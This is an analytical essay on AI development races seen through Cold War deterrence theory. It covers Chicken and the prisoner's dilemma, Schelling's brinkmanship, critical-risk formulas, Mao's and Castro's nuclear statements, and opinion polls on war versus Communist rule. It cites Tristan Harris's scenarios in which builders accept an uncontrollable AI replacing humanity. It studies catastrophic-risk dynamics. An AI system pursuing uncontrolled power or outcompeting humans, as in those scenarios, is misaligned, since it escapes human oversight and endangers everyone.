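# Technology Races in Which Catastrophe Is Not Equally Bad for Every Player

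## What mutual deterrence requires, and what changes when players fear catastrophe unequally

Mutual deterrence is restraint that holds because each side expects an attack or a reckless move to leave it worse off than holding back would. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each ruin the other with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a first strike, and deterrence theorists generally assumed that both governments would rather give way in a dispute than fight a general nuclear war. The race to build very capable AI also carries a risk of shared disaster, but whether that risk restrains anyone depends on how the contestants rank the possible outcomes.

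Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued in November 2025 that some AI builders rank the possible outcomes differently from any nuclear power. In an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, he called nuclear war an "omni-lose-lose outcome". Everyone wants to avoid it and knows that the others do too, he said, and this knowledge pushed governments into a non-proliferation treaty. By contrast, he said, someone whose AI wipes out humanity may take some comfort in having built it.

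Harris asked the listener to consider three scenarios as a company head would see them. In the best one, the AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as its builder wants, and also controllable, so the builder gets to be "God and emperor of the world". In the second, the AI is aligned but not controllable. It runs human affairs and outcompetes everyone at everything, which the builder can still regard as not so bad. In the third, the AI is neither aligned nor controllable, and everybody dies, but the builder has created the digital god that replaced them. Harris's example was the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who would die with everyone else and leave behind a god that speaks Chinese instead of English.

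This argument about motives doesn't prove what any particular builder wants, and Harris's evidence for it is mostly private remarks he heard secondhand. He also didn't extend it to governments. In the same interview, he said that the Chinese Communist Party cares most about survival and control, and so wants uncontrollable AI no more than Americans do. But the claim is definite enough to express in game theory, which can show exactly which part of deterrence would fail if the claim were true.

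### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves available to them, and the value each player puts on every outcome. Three outcomes are enough to model a standoff or a race. A player can win, concede, or meet catastrophe, which here means an outcome that destroys or permanently disempowers all contestants or all of humanity. If a move could lead to more than one outcome, its expected utility is the average of those outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player could do better by changing only their own move.

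The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. From best to worst, each player ranks the outcomes as defecting while the other cooperates, both cooperating, both defecting, and cooperating while the other defects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, defecting is then better whatever the other player does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI-safety scenarios built on classic games, presents an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. A defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival state. Joint limits would keep rough parity, racing ahead alone would bring a decisive edge, and racing by both would bring a costly and dangerous competition.

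Chicken is named after what the textbook chapter *Social Dilemmas* describes as a foolish game, in which two drivers head toward each other and whoever swerves loses. Each player's ranking of outcomes differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two worst outcomes. Swerving alone is humiliating, but a crash is worse, so the sensible move depends on what the other driver does, and there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. *GT-HarmBench* classifies brinkmanship as Chicken and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time.

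Mutual deterrence requires a game of Chicken, in which both drivers rank a crash as the worst outcome. If one driver would rather crash than be the only one to swerve, that driver has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, and going straight is best whatever the other does. The other driver still has the preferences of Chicken and will swerve if they know this about their opponent. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which the driver who fears the crash less wins and nobody dies. Unequal fear therefore need not produce a catastrophe, and its first effect is to let the less fearful player win. A crash becomes the equilibrium when both drivers would rather crash than swerve alone, and it becomes possible when the more fearful driver misjudges the opponent.

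*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) makes a similar point with a richer model in which players hold on while the risk of disaster grows, and some opponents are "wild", meaning they never concede. An ordinary player who has learned that the opponent is wild cannot win and would only add to the risk by continuing, so the danger lies in the period before the player learns this.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

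Chicken as described so far leaves out a problem that occupied Cold War strategists. If general nuclear war is the worst outcome for both sides, neither can credibly threaten to start one on purpose. When a government says "withdraw or we all die", its opponent can reply that it would never carry out the threat.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, found a way around this. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) observed that a threat can work even when nobody would carry it out deliberately, provided that the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands. If two people are in a rowing boat, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is not believable. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is a believable threat, because the danger is then real and both people share it. Schelling also imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside,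 which spins once a day and sets off total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner cannot stop it until the other side complies, so the owner has to accept a small daily chance of war but never has to choose it.

Real governments have no such box, but Schelling thought crises contain natural substitutes. Forces on alert may react to a false alarm, officers may act on delegated authority, and a cabinet's decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm. A person on it may fall "in spite of his own best efforts to save himself", and brinkmanship means stepping onto it while roped to an adversary, who would fall too.

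Threatening a rival by creating a shared risk exposes both sides to that risk immediately, so the threatener must be able to bear it too. Schelling pictured a driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing away his gun. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, speeding would not work, because the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never reach sixty. The tactic requires speeds that are somewhat dangerous, and the danger must pass once the other side gives in. Schelling also warned that surviving one round is no evidence that it was safe, just as in Russian roulette.

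According to the political scientist Robert Powell, in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), brinkmanship may describe a conflict if there is an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and if their efforts to get their way raise the risk of that outcome. Modellers usually assume this ranking from the start. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, for instance, two states dispute an asset that neither values enough to launch a nuclear first strike over.

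An AI race plausibly meets the condition about risk. A developer who cuts safety testing short to stay ahead raises the probability of a disaster it has not chosen, much like the person rocking the boat. Harris disputes the condition about ranking. Regardless of anyone's motives, an AI race also differs from Schelling's slope, where the danger subsides for both sides when one gives in. In an AI race, the winner may go on building. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes the extreme case, in which waiting does not lower the probability of catastrophe.

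### Critical risk

How much danger will a player put up with before conceding? Write W for the value the player puts on winning, Q for conceding and K for catastrophe. Suppose that pressing on brings victory unless catastrophe comes first, and that catastrophe comes with probability r. Pressing on then has an expected utility of (1 − r)W + rK, while conceding gives Q for certain. The player presses on as long as

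$$(1-r)W + rK \ge Q,$$

and solving for r gives

$$r \le \frac{W-Q}{W-K}.$$

The fraction on the right is the player's critical risk, the highest probability of catastrophe that the player will accept rather than concede. Powell calls this quantity "resolve" and writes it as (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the payoff from prevailing, s the loss from submitting and d the loss from disaster.

| Winning (W) | Conceding (Q) | Catastrophe (K) | Critical risk |
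|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −90 | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | −40 | −90 | 50% |

The player in the top row concedes once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If K rises to −10, the same player will accept a risk of up to 50%. At K = 0, catastrophe is no worse than conceding, so the player will accept any risk. If K rises above Q, the fraction exceeds 100%. The player then prefers certain catastrophe to conceding, and has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma rather than Chicken.

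The player in the bottom row considers catastrophe as bad, relative to winning, as the player in the top row does, but tolerates a 50% risk of it because they hate losing. Hating defeat therefore has the same effect here as minding catastrophe less, and an observer could not tell the two 50% players apart by their behavior in this standoff.

The effect of K is also very uneven. Lowering K from −90 to −190 reduces the critical risk from 10% to about 5%, while raising K from −10 to 0 increases it by fifty percentage points. Players who all consider catastrophe far worse than conceding will be similarly cautious even if they disagree about how much worse it is, but restraint breaks down when K is close to Q.

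The calculation also works in reverse. A person who would sincerely accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe rather than concede must think the drop from conceding to catastrophe is at most four times as large as the gain from conceding to winning. This helps interpret statements about acceptable risk, but it assumes that pressing on is certain to win if catastrophe is avoided. If the player in the top row would then have only an even chance of winning, and would otherwise be defeated, the tolerable risk drops from 10% to about 5%. For a related reason, states in Powell's model generally back down well before the danger reaches the limit of their resolve, because they are unsure how determined their opponent is.

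The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen introduced this idea in 1930, before nuclear weapons existed, in a theory of bargaining. Each bargainer has made an offer and can hold out at the risk of a breakdown. With K, the value of breakdown, set to zero, a bargainer's critical risk is what they would lose by accepting the other's offer, divided by what their own offer is worth to them. According to *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation*, the player with the smaller critical risk should concede next. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, discussed Zeuthen's theory alongside John Nash's. The concessions in Zeuthen's theory lead to Nash's solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains.

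That result assumes that both bargainers perceive the costs of disagreement in the same way. *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining* (Crawford, 1980) showed that the theory's conclusions can change sharply if those perceptions differ even slightly. Whether the conclusions do change sharply depends on how optimistic the bargainers' prior beliefs about those costs are.

The term "critical risk" appears in the work of Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, who applied it to a different decision. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered Soviet leaders who must either wait or launch a nuclear strike. Striking first gives them a known, bad result. Waiting gives them peace, unless the United States attacks. Their critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which they would be indifferent:

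$$\frac{\text{peace} - \text{striking first}}{\text{peace} - \text{being struck first}}.$$

This is again a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, but here the gamble is to wait. Ellsberg therefore wanted the critical risk to be high. He worried that vulnerable American missiles in Europe would lower it, because they would make being struck first much worse for the Soviet Union but striking first only a little worse. A high critical risk makes a player dangerous in a standoff over who concedes, but patient in Ellsberg's problem of preemption, where a player acts early to stop a rival from acting first.

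The effect of minding catastrophe less depends on the decision a player faces. Suppose Soviet leaders value peace at 0, striking first at −50 and being struck at −100. They then prefer to strike first only if they think the risk of being struck is above 50%, their critical risk. If they come to mind every kind of nuclear war half as much, both negative values halve and the critical risk stays at 50%. If they instead mind only being struck less, valuing it at −60, the critical risk rises to 83% and they become less likely to strike first.

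### Why the comparison is about ratios

The payoffs in the table are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent the gambles a player would take. They don't show that catastrophe hurts the player with −90 nine times as much as the player with −10. We can choose the numbers for two outcomes arbitrarily, and the player's choices then determine the rest. Suppose we set catastrophe at 0 and winning at 100 for the player in the top row. That player is indifferent between conceding and a 10% risk of catastrophe, so conceding must be worth 90. The critical risk is (100 − 90)/100, which is still 10%.

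We cannot tell from people's choices whether a unit on one person's utility scale equals a unit on another's, because stretching or shifting either scale leaves the choices unchanged. Many economists and philosophers have concluded that comparing utilities between people is meaningless. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thought they exaggerated. People make such comparisons whenever they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and these judgements can be meaningful even though they are sometimes wrong. But he conceded that some cases may be hopeless. For example, an outsider cannot tell whether admirers of a very esoteric art form enjoy it deeply or deceive themselves. A builder's pleasure in a digital successor to humanity looks like a similar case.

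Deterrence does not require comparing one player's payoffs with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the prisoner's dilemma, where the argument needs only each player's own ranking of the outcomes. Critical risks are probabilities, so they can be compared directly across players. To say that catastrophe is not equally bad for every player is to say that players differ in the ratio of how much worse catastrophe is than conceding to how much better winning is than conceding, with each player measured on their own scale.

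### Three differences in preference and one in belief

Harris's argument runs together several reasons why a contestant might press on. They call for separate treatment, because they respond to different remedies.

In the simplest case, one player regards catastrophe as less bad than the others do, whoever causes it, and K moves up toward Q.

Enmity, the amount a player loses when a rival succeeds safely, affects Q. At an enmity of 1, the rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster, so Q equals K and the critical risk is 100%, however bad the player considers catastrophe. Harris describes something close to this when he voices the fear of a builder who expects a rival with worse values to be the first to reach AGI (AI that matches humans at most cognitive work). The builder would then be "forever a slave to their future", and could fear this without being indifferent to human extinction.

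Owner preference means minding a catastrophe less when one's own system caused it and carries one's values. K then has one value for a catastrophe the player causes and another for one a rival causes. Harris says nuclear war lacks this element, which is easy to mistake for general indifference. The two have different effects when a rival could still cause a catastrophe after a player concedes. Suppose that a rival left to itself has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, that pressing on shuts the rival out, and that winning is worth 10 and a safe defeat 0, as before.

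A player who values every catastrophe at −10 values conceding at −2 and accepts up to a 60% risk of catastrophe from its own system. A player who values its own catastrophe at −10 but the rival's at −90 values conceding at −18. Since that is worse than certain catastrophe from its own system, this player accepts any level of risk from that system. The player with the owner preference is therefore more reckless than the one who rates all catastrophes equally, because it dreads the rival's catastrophe so much.

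Belief can produce much of this without any unusual preference. A player who values every catastrophe at −90, whoever causes it, has a critical risk of 10% if conceding ends the danger. If the same player believes the rival will carry on with a 20% chance of disaster, the critical risk rises to 28%. If the player thinks catastrophe is certain whoever builds, conceding is worth no more than catastrophe itself, and every risk is acceptable, even to a person who dreads the end of humanity. A slight owner preference would then be enough to tip the choice toward building. Harris puts great weight on this belief, saying that the comfort of having built the thing "starts by the belief that this is inevitable".

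Players may also disagree about how dangerous their own work is. Suppose one developer has a critical risk of 10% and puts the danger at 2%, while another has a critical risk of 50% and puts it at 40%. Both continue. If they saw convincing evidence that the true figure is 30%, the first would stop, while the second, having expected worse, would be relieved and continue. Better safety research would therefore restrain the first developer, but restraining the second would require changing what it wants or what it loses by conceding.

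Players' own statements about how much they fear catastrophe are of limited use, because players can gain by misstating it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in March 1959, lists ways to make a costly threat believable, including appearing irrational or, like Hitler, actually being irrational. In Chicken, a player gains by seeming not to mind a crash. A leader who claims not to fear nuclear war may mean it, or may be trying to get an opponent to back down. The head of an AI company who needs the trust of regulators and staff has the opposite incentive, to sound more afraid than the company's conduct would suggest.

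## The Cuban missile crisis and leaders who spoke of accepting nuclear war

Mao Zedong in 1957 and Fidel Castro in 1962 are the best-known apparent exceptions to the assumption that Cold War leaders would rather concede than fight a nuclear war. Both spoke calmly of a war they expected to devastate their own countries, and neither controlled a nuclear weapon at the time.

### What Mao told the Moscow conference

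On 18 November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Mao addressed a conference of Communist parties in Moscow. He wanted to convince the delegates that the West had fallen behind for good, and he complained that some of them still thought America was strong. He guessed that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said that this was probably too low (Mao 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech at the Moscow Conference*, translated by Sergey Radchenko). He called the prospect "very scary" but said that losing even half would not be that bad. As he had already told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within a century.

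Mao was talking about a war that the imperialists imposed, not one he proposed to start. He asked for fifteen years of peace, in which he expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States economically and China to overtake Britain. He therefore ranked peace first and a nuclear war that destroyed imperialism somewhere below it. He never said where he would rank surrender, but his readiness to halt China's construction and fight suggests that he put it last.

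Even on a literal reading, Mao predicted a war that some people would survive and his own side would win. He did not say that he would accept the destruction of everyone. He called Nehru more pessimistic than himself, so they disagreed at least partly about what nuclear weapons would do. If Nehru had convinced him that nobody would be left to build socialism, Mao would have lost his consolation without changing his values.

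### Castro's letter and Khrushchev's answer

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, while American forces prepared for air strikes and an invasion. At two in the morning on 27 October, Castro visited the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, and spent five hours drafting a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

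In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, dated the previous day, Castro (1962) predicted an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thought an air strike on selected targets was most likely, and in that case he asked Moscow only to trust that Cuba would resist. If the Americans instead launched a full invasion to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever".

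Alekseev, the Soviet ambassador, asked Castro outright whether he meant that the Soviet Union should strike first. According to the ambassador's report, quoted in *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018), Castro replied that he did not want to say so directly, but that under certain circumstances they should forestall the enemy instead of waiting for the first nuclear blow. He saw only a 5 percent chance that the Americans would not attack.

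Khrushchev's considered reply, dated 30 October, appears in Castro and Khrushchev (1962), *Cuban Missile Crisis*. By then he had agreed to withdraw the missiles in exchange for an American promise not to invade. He told Castro that the proposal was wrong because a nuclear strike would have started a world war in which the whole socialist bloc suffered greatly and Cuba burned first. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die", he wrote. He then compared two outcomes, much as a game theorist would, and thought that mutual concessions and an intact Cuba were clearly better than an American attack and thermonuclear war.

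Castro objected that Khrushchev had misread him. According to Alekseev (1962), in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, Castro said he had meant only the case of aggression against Cuba, with Soviet soldiers dying beside Cubans, and wondered whether the translation was at fault. Alekseev replied that the translation was correct and that Moscow had understood the condition. Thirty years later, at a conference in Havana, he blamed his own imperfect Spanish instead, according to the dwkcommentaries blog post *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that Castro had wanted a strike before any American attack, to save the missiles. The wording of the letter supports Castro, who asked for a nuclear strike only after an invasion had begun. But that strike would have come before the Americans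 had used nuclear weapons, so he was still asking Khrushchev to start a nuclear war.

In a further letter of 31 October, which dwkcommentaries also quotes, Castro came closest to stating that he preferred a grave risk of annihilation to backing down. He wrote that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, and that this had not led them to ask Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles or to yield.

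Castro's request for a nuclear strike is weaker evidence of such a preference. In 1992 he recalled that he had been certain an invasion would lead to nuclear war, and said that everyone in Cuba was resigned to disappearing. If he believed an invasion would bring nuclear war, the only question left after one was who would strike first. The leaders in Ellsberg's preemption problem, who must strike or wait, would also strike if they were sure the enemy was about to. Someone who dreaded nuclear war as much as Khrushchev did could have given Castro's advice if they were as certain as he was.

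### Why danger comes from uncertainty about resolve

Powell uses models to explain what decides a confrontation like the one between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He starts with two states that know each other's resolve, his name for critical risk. Suppose one has a resolve of 10% and the other 50%. The first state knows that however hard it pushes, the second will push harder. It therefore concedes immediately, rather than run some risk of war and concede later anyway, and there is no crisis. The states do not need to know the exact figures, as long as both know which of them is more resolute.

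Crises therefore happen only when each state thinks that it might be the more resolute one. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster grows as the crisis continues, and each state decides how far to let it grow. If one state will accept a risk of up to 5% and the other up to 30%, the first backs down when the risk reaches 5%, unless disaster comes sooner. The second state never has to run the extra risk it would have accepted. Powell likens this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays the second-highest bid.

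A state deciding how far to go weighs the chance that its opponent is about to give in against the added chance of disaster. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks the other's resolve is as likely to be above 10% as below it. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

Powell also varied how tough a state believes its opponent to be. If the opponent is almost certainly weak, there is little danger, because it soon gives in. As the opponent's reputation improves, the state becomes unsure which of them would outlast the other, and the danger rises. Once the opponent is almost certainly tougher, the state gives way early and the danger falls again. In the model, then, danger is greatest when two rivals look evenly matched, and a leader known to be fearless is a safer opponent than one who only might be. The model also applies to "rogue" states, unless they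 would rather suffer nuclear retaliation than back down, and Powell found little evidence that any would.

His analysis of missile defense shows what happens when one side comes to mind a nuclear attack less. In his formula for resolve, (w + s)/(w + d), a defense with effectiveness e, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, reduces the cost of an attack from d to (1 − e)d. The state then acts as though its resolve were

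$$\frac{w+s}{w+(1-e)d}.$$

If a state values prevailing at 10, submitting at 0 and suffering a nuclear attack at −90, a defense that halves the damage from an attack raises its resolve from 10% to about 18%. When the state had been clearly less resolute than its opponent, the defense narrows that gap. The state then intervenes more often and pushes harder, which raises the probability of a nuclear attack. Powell found that the defense would have to be almost flawless before that probability dropped below its original level.

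In the formula, Mao's expectation that half of humanity would survive reduces d, just as a missile defense would. If the bolder side comes to fear war even less, the other side has a clearer reason to concede. The danger grows when the more cautious side comes to fear war less, because the two sides then fear it about equally and are more likely to test each other.

### A fearless ally without the weapons

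Blight and Lang count more than 43,000 Soviet troops and 162 nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis, with the nuclear forces under Soviet control. In Powell's model, a small nuclear state whose regime is fighting for survival can deter an invasion because it will usually be more resolute than the United States, which has less at stake. Cuba would have matched that description if it had had its own missiles. But Khrushchev had to decide how much risk to run, and for him losing the missiles was a humiliation, while general war meant ruin. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba made it easier for him to concede. Khrushchev told Castro that the settlement was a great victory. He would have said the same to any angry ally, but the promise did give him part of what he had sent the missiles to achieve.

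Castro could still make the crisis more dangerous. He had mobilized fifty anti-aircraft batteries, his entire reserve, and ordered their crews to shoot at American planes. When a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 27 October, Khrushchev at first blamed the Cubans. In Schelling's rowing boat analogy, Castro was a third passenger who could rock the boat but had no say in when the contest ended.

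Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's finding that when a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, states compensate by giving in sooner. Castro's letter seems to have had this effect on Khrushchev. In a book on the Havana conference, summarized by dwkcommentaries, James Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch concluded that Castro wrote to strengthen Khrushchev's nerve but instead helped push him toward backing down. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) likewise judges that Castro's zeal probably contributed to the withdrawal. But the letter cannot have started Khrushchev's search for a way out. Khrushchev's *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) shows that his message of 26 October reached the American embassy that afternoon, well before Castro sat down with the Soviet ambassador.

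### Testing the words against conduct

The superpowers' agreement infuriated Castro, but he did not use force to wreck it. On 28 October he told Khrushchev that Cuban batteries would hold their fire while negotiations lasted, though he still refused to allow inspections on Cuban soil. This is consistent with a leader who might fight to the death against an invasion but did not want war for its own sake. In a 1992 television interview quoted in The Militant, he said Cuba had wanted a solution, "but an honorable solution".

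Historians disagree more about why Castro wrote his letter than about whether he meant it. Unredacted holds that he was ready to sacrifice his country to promote socialism. Blight and Lang also think he was sincere, but insist that he was rational and not suicidal, because he had concluded that Cuba was doomed whatever he did. They add that he preferred martyrdom to a meaningless death. The language of martyrdom comes from their commentary and from recollections thirty years later, not from the letter. Blight, Allyn and Welch think Castro chose his words to strengthen a wavering ally's resolve. He could have done that and still meant every word, so we cannot judge from the letter alone how much of his calm was for Khrushchev's benefit.

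There is a better test for Mao, because China entered a crisis with the United States less than a year after his speech. On 23 August 1958, Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy, an island just off the mainland that the Chinese Nationalists held from their base on Taiwan. The United States, which had a treaty to defend Taiwan, sent a large naval force. In *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council* (1958), given in Beijing two weeks into the bombardment, Mao said that both the Americans and the Chinese were afraid of war. He thought that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, feared China more than China feared him. Mao said that the United States had put its neck in a Chinese noose by extending its protection to the offshore islands, and that China could kick the Americans whenever it liked.

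This is very close to Powell's balance of resolve, and it contradicts the idea that Mao did not mind war. Mao also took care to keep the risk of war small. Chinese gunners fired on Nationalist positions and supply boats but avoided the American ships escorting the boats. The day after Mao's speech, his premier, Zhou Enlai, offered to resume talks with Washington, and in October China suspended the shelling, then resumed it only on alternate days. Still, Mao accepted some risk by bombarding an island that a nuclear power might defend when China had no bomb.

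Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, in their 2005 biography *Mao: The Unknown Story*, take the Moscow remarks as evidence that Mao would have let hundreds of millions die. Other historians give more weight to what he did. John Lewis and Xue Litai, in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), trace China's 1955 decision to build nuclear weapons to American nuclear threats, which Mao evidently took seriously. Chen Jian, in *Mao's China and the Cold War* (2001), explains the shelling of Quemoy largely by Mao's wish to mobilize the Chinese people for the Great Leap Forward, his program of rapid industrialization. International tension helped that effort, but a nuclear war would have ended it. The record of 1958 supports these historians, although it cannot show what Mao would have done if the United States had invaded China, the kind of case he had described in Moscow.

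Mao also had good reason to sound braver than he was. In Powell's model, a state does better when its opponent believes it is more resolute, because the opponent then pushes less hard. This incentive is especially strong for a government without nuclear weapons, since a nuclear threat is useless against someone who does not fear it. In November 1958 the official weekly *Peking Review* (1958) accordingly published Mao's sayings on imperialism as a "paper tiger", but not his remark about being afraid. However, a frightened leader can easily say the same things, so a sensible opponent discounts them. Real fearlessness does not always help either. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) found that when each side is unsure of the other's resolve, a more resolute state can be less likely to prevail.

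In Moscow, Mao told allies behind closed doors that China had only grenades and that its "elder brother", the Soviet Union, had the bomb. Like Castro five years later, he was urging boldness on the government that would have to do the fighting. In a letter to Castro after the missile crisis, now at the National Security Archive, the writer, apparently Khrushchev, complained of unnamed socialist leaders who lectured others on how to act but had taken no steps themselves.

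### Why a fearless player is more dangerous in a race

A nuclear crisis stops being dangerous when the more cautious side gives in, so the risk rises only as high as that side will accept. In the example above, that was 5%, and it would still have been 5% if the bolder state had been willing to accept 90%.

In a technology race, the danger comes from what each contestant builds. Suppose two AI developers have the same limits of 5% and 30%, and the cautious one drops out when the risk reaches 5%. The bolder one can keep building more capable systems until the risk reaches 30%, so its limit now matters most. The winner might use its lead to slow down and test more carefully, which would keep the risk lower. But the cautious developer cannot ensure this by dropping out, whereas Khrushchev could keep the risk down by withdrawing his missiles.

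Knowing which side is more resolute also helps less in an AI race than in a nuclear crisis. A developer that learns its rival is fearless has less reason to concede, because it has to expect the rival to go on taking risks alone. Castro needed Khrushchev's agreement to act on his view of nuclear war, whereas the head of an AI company who does not fear catastrophe already controls the system that might cause it.

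## Cold War polls and arguments on nuclear war or Communist rule

Castro and Mao were speaking to allies and had reasons to sound brave. During the same years, pollsters asked ordinary people in Western countries about a similar choice, between nuclear war and Communist rule. Many also said they would choose nuclear war, but the share varied greatly with the country and the question.

The longest series comes from West Germany, a likely battlefield in any war between the two alliances. The Institut für Demoskopie, a polling institute, asked people whether it mattered more to defend democracy, even at the price of nuclear war, or to stay out of a war, even if the country then came under Communist rule. Rattinger's *The Federal Republic of Germany* collects the results from 1955 to 1981.

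During the Berlin crisis, which began in 1958 and peaked in 1961, British Gallup pollsters asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time called the question loaded when it reported the results. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit on civil defense, puts the share of Americans who preferred nuclear war to communism in 1961 at 82%, but it doesn't name the pollster or give the question's wording.

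| Country and date | Nuclear war | Communist rule | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, May 1955 | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| West Germany, April 1956 | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| West Germany, March 1959 | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| West Germany, July 1960 | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| West Germany, February 1979 | 23% | 52% | 25% |
| West Germany, July 1981 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Britain, Berlin crisis | 21% | 31% | 48% |
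| United States, 1961 | 82% | not given | not given |

Among people who made a choice, 40% of Britons and 44% of West Germans in 1960 preferred war. The overall British and West German results differ mainly because far more Britons refused to answer. Refusals cannot explain why the American figure was higher, since the British figure would have reached only 69% even if every Briton who refused had preferred war.

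Some of that gap may come from the wording of the questions, and some from how destructive people expected a nuclear war to be. Only 3% of Britons believed they had a good chance of surviving one. If Americans imagined a more survivable war, the two publics were choosing between different outcomes, much as Mao and Nehru were.

### Why the answers are hard to interpret

The West German armed forces' social science institute asked people about defense in 1977, 1979 and 1980. Of those who answered, about three quarters wanted the country to resist an attack. Support fell to about 60% if the fighting would take place mainly on West German soil, and to about a fifth if defense meant using nuclear weapons there. Rattinger suggested that people might accept nuclear weapons as a deterrent but refuse to fight with them, or that they might simply like the word "defense" and like it less as the interviewer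 added unpleasant details. He thought the data could not show which explanation was right.

People also gave very different answers when they didn't have to choose between nuclear war and communist rule. In February 1982, another West German survey asked what people would accept to preserve peace. Only 5% would accept living in a socialist country, and a further 15% said "maybe". Seven months earlier, 45% had chosen to avoid war even if that meant a communist government, but that question offered nuclear war as the only alternative. In 1982, people could hope to keep the peace some other way.

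The institute also worded its question as if a war would save democracy. In September 1960, only 19% of West Germans thought defense against an Eastern attack was possible even with their allies' help, while 37% thought it impossible and the rest did not know. People who expected to lose had little reason to choose war, however much they hated Communism.

Answering a poll has no real consequences for the respondent, so people may use their answers to show which side they are on. In July 1961 President Kennedy told Americans, "We seek peace—but we shall not surrender", which Goldberg (2014), in *Crisis at Home*, singles out as the climax of his speech on Berlin. Anyone who then told an interviewer that they would rather live under Communism was contradicting the president in front of a stranger. This probably inflated the American figure, though nobody can say by how much. One contributor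 to *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a symposium of American and European intellectuals, rejected both slogans, writing that the extreme choice might come one day but that it was pointless to make it in advance while other courses remained open.

Americans were more cautious about an actual dispute. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reports a Gallup poll from September 1962, a month before Kennedy announced the presence of missiles in Cuba. Americans opposed sending troops to help overthrow Castro by 61% to 23%. Half of them thought an invasion would probably bring all-out war with the Soviet Union, and only 19% of this group wanted to invade, compared with 36% of those who thought such a war unlikely. This is consistent with the 82%, because a Communist government in Havana is much less bad for Americans than one in Washington. But it suggests that people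 care how likely war is, and the poll questions about war or Communist rule did not mention probability.

### What the polls imply about critical risk

To turn the American and British results into critical risks, we have to assume that everyone answered sincerely and had the same two outcomes in mind, that nuclear war counts as catastrophe and Communist rule as conceding, and that everyone prefers peace with freedom to either. We can then give peace with freedom a value of 100 and nuclear war a value of 0 for each person. If Communist rule is worth Q to that person, their critical risk is (100 − Q)/100.

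A person who prefers war to Communist rule has a Q below zero, and so a critical risk above 100%. On these assumptions, 82% of Americans and at least 21% of Britons are in this group.

We can learn much less from the polls about people who preferred Communist rule to nuclear war. A Briton who values Communist rule at 90 has a critical risk of 10%, meaning they would run up to a 10% risk of nuclear war to avoid it, while one who values it at 10 has a critical risk of 90%. Both would tell Gallup they would rather be Red than dead. The second is nearly as willing to risk war as the Americans who chose it, so the two countries' values could differ greatly or only slightly, on either side of zero. Pollsters asked people to choose between two certainties, but governments in a crisis were deciding whether to run risks well short of certainty.

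### Voters and their governments

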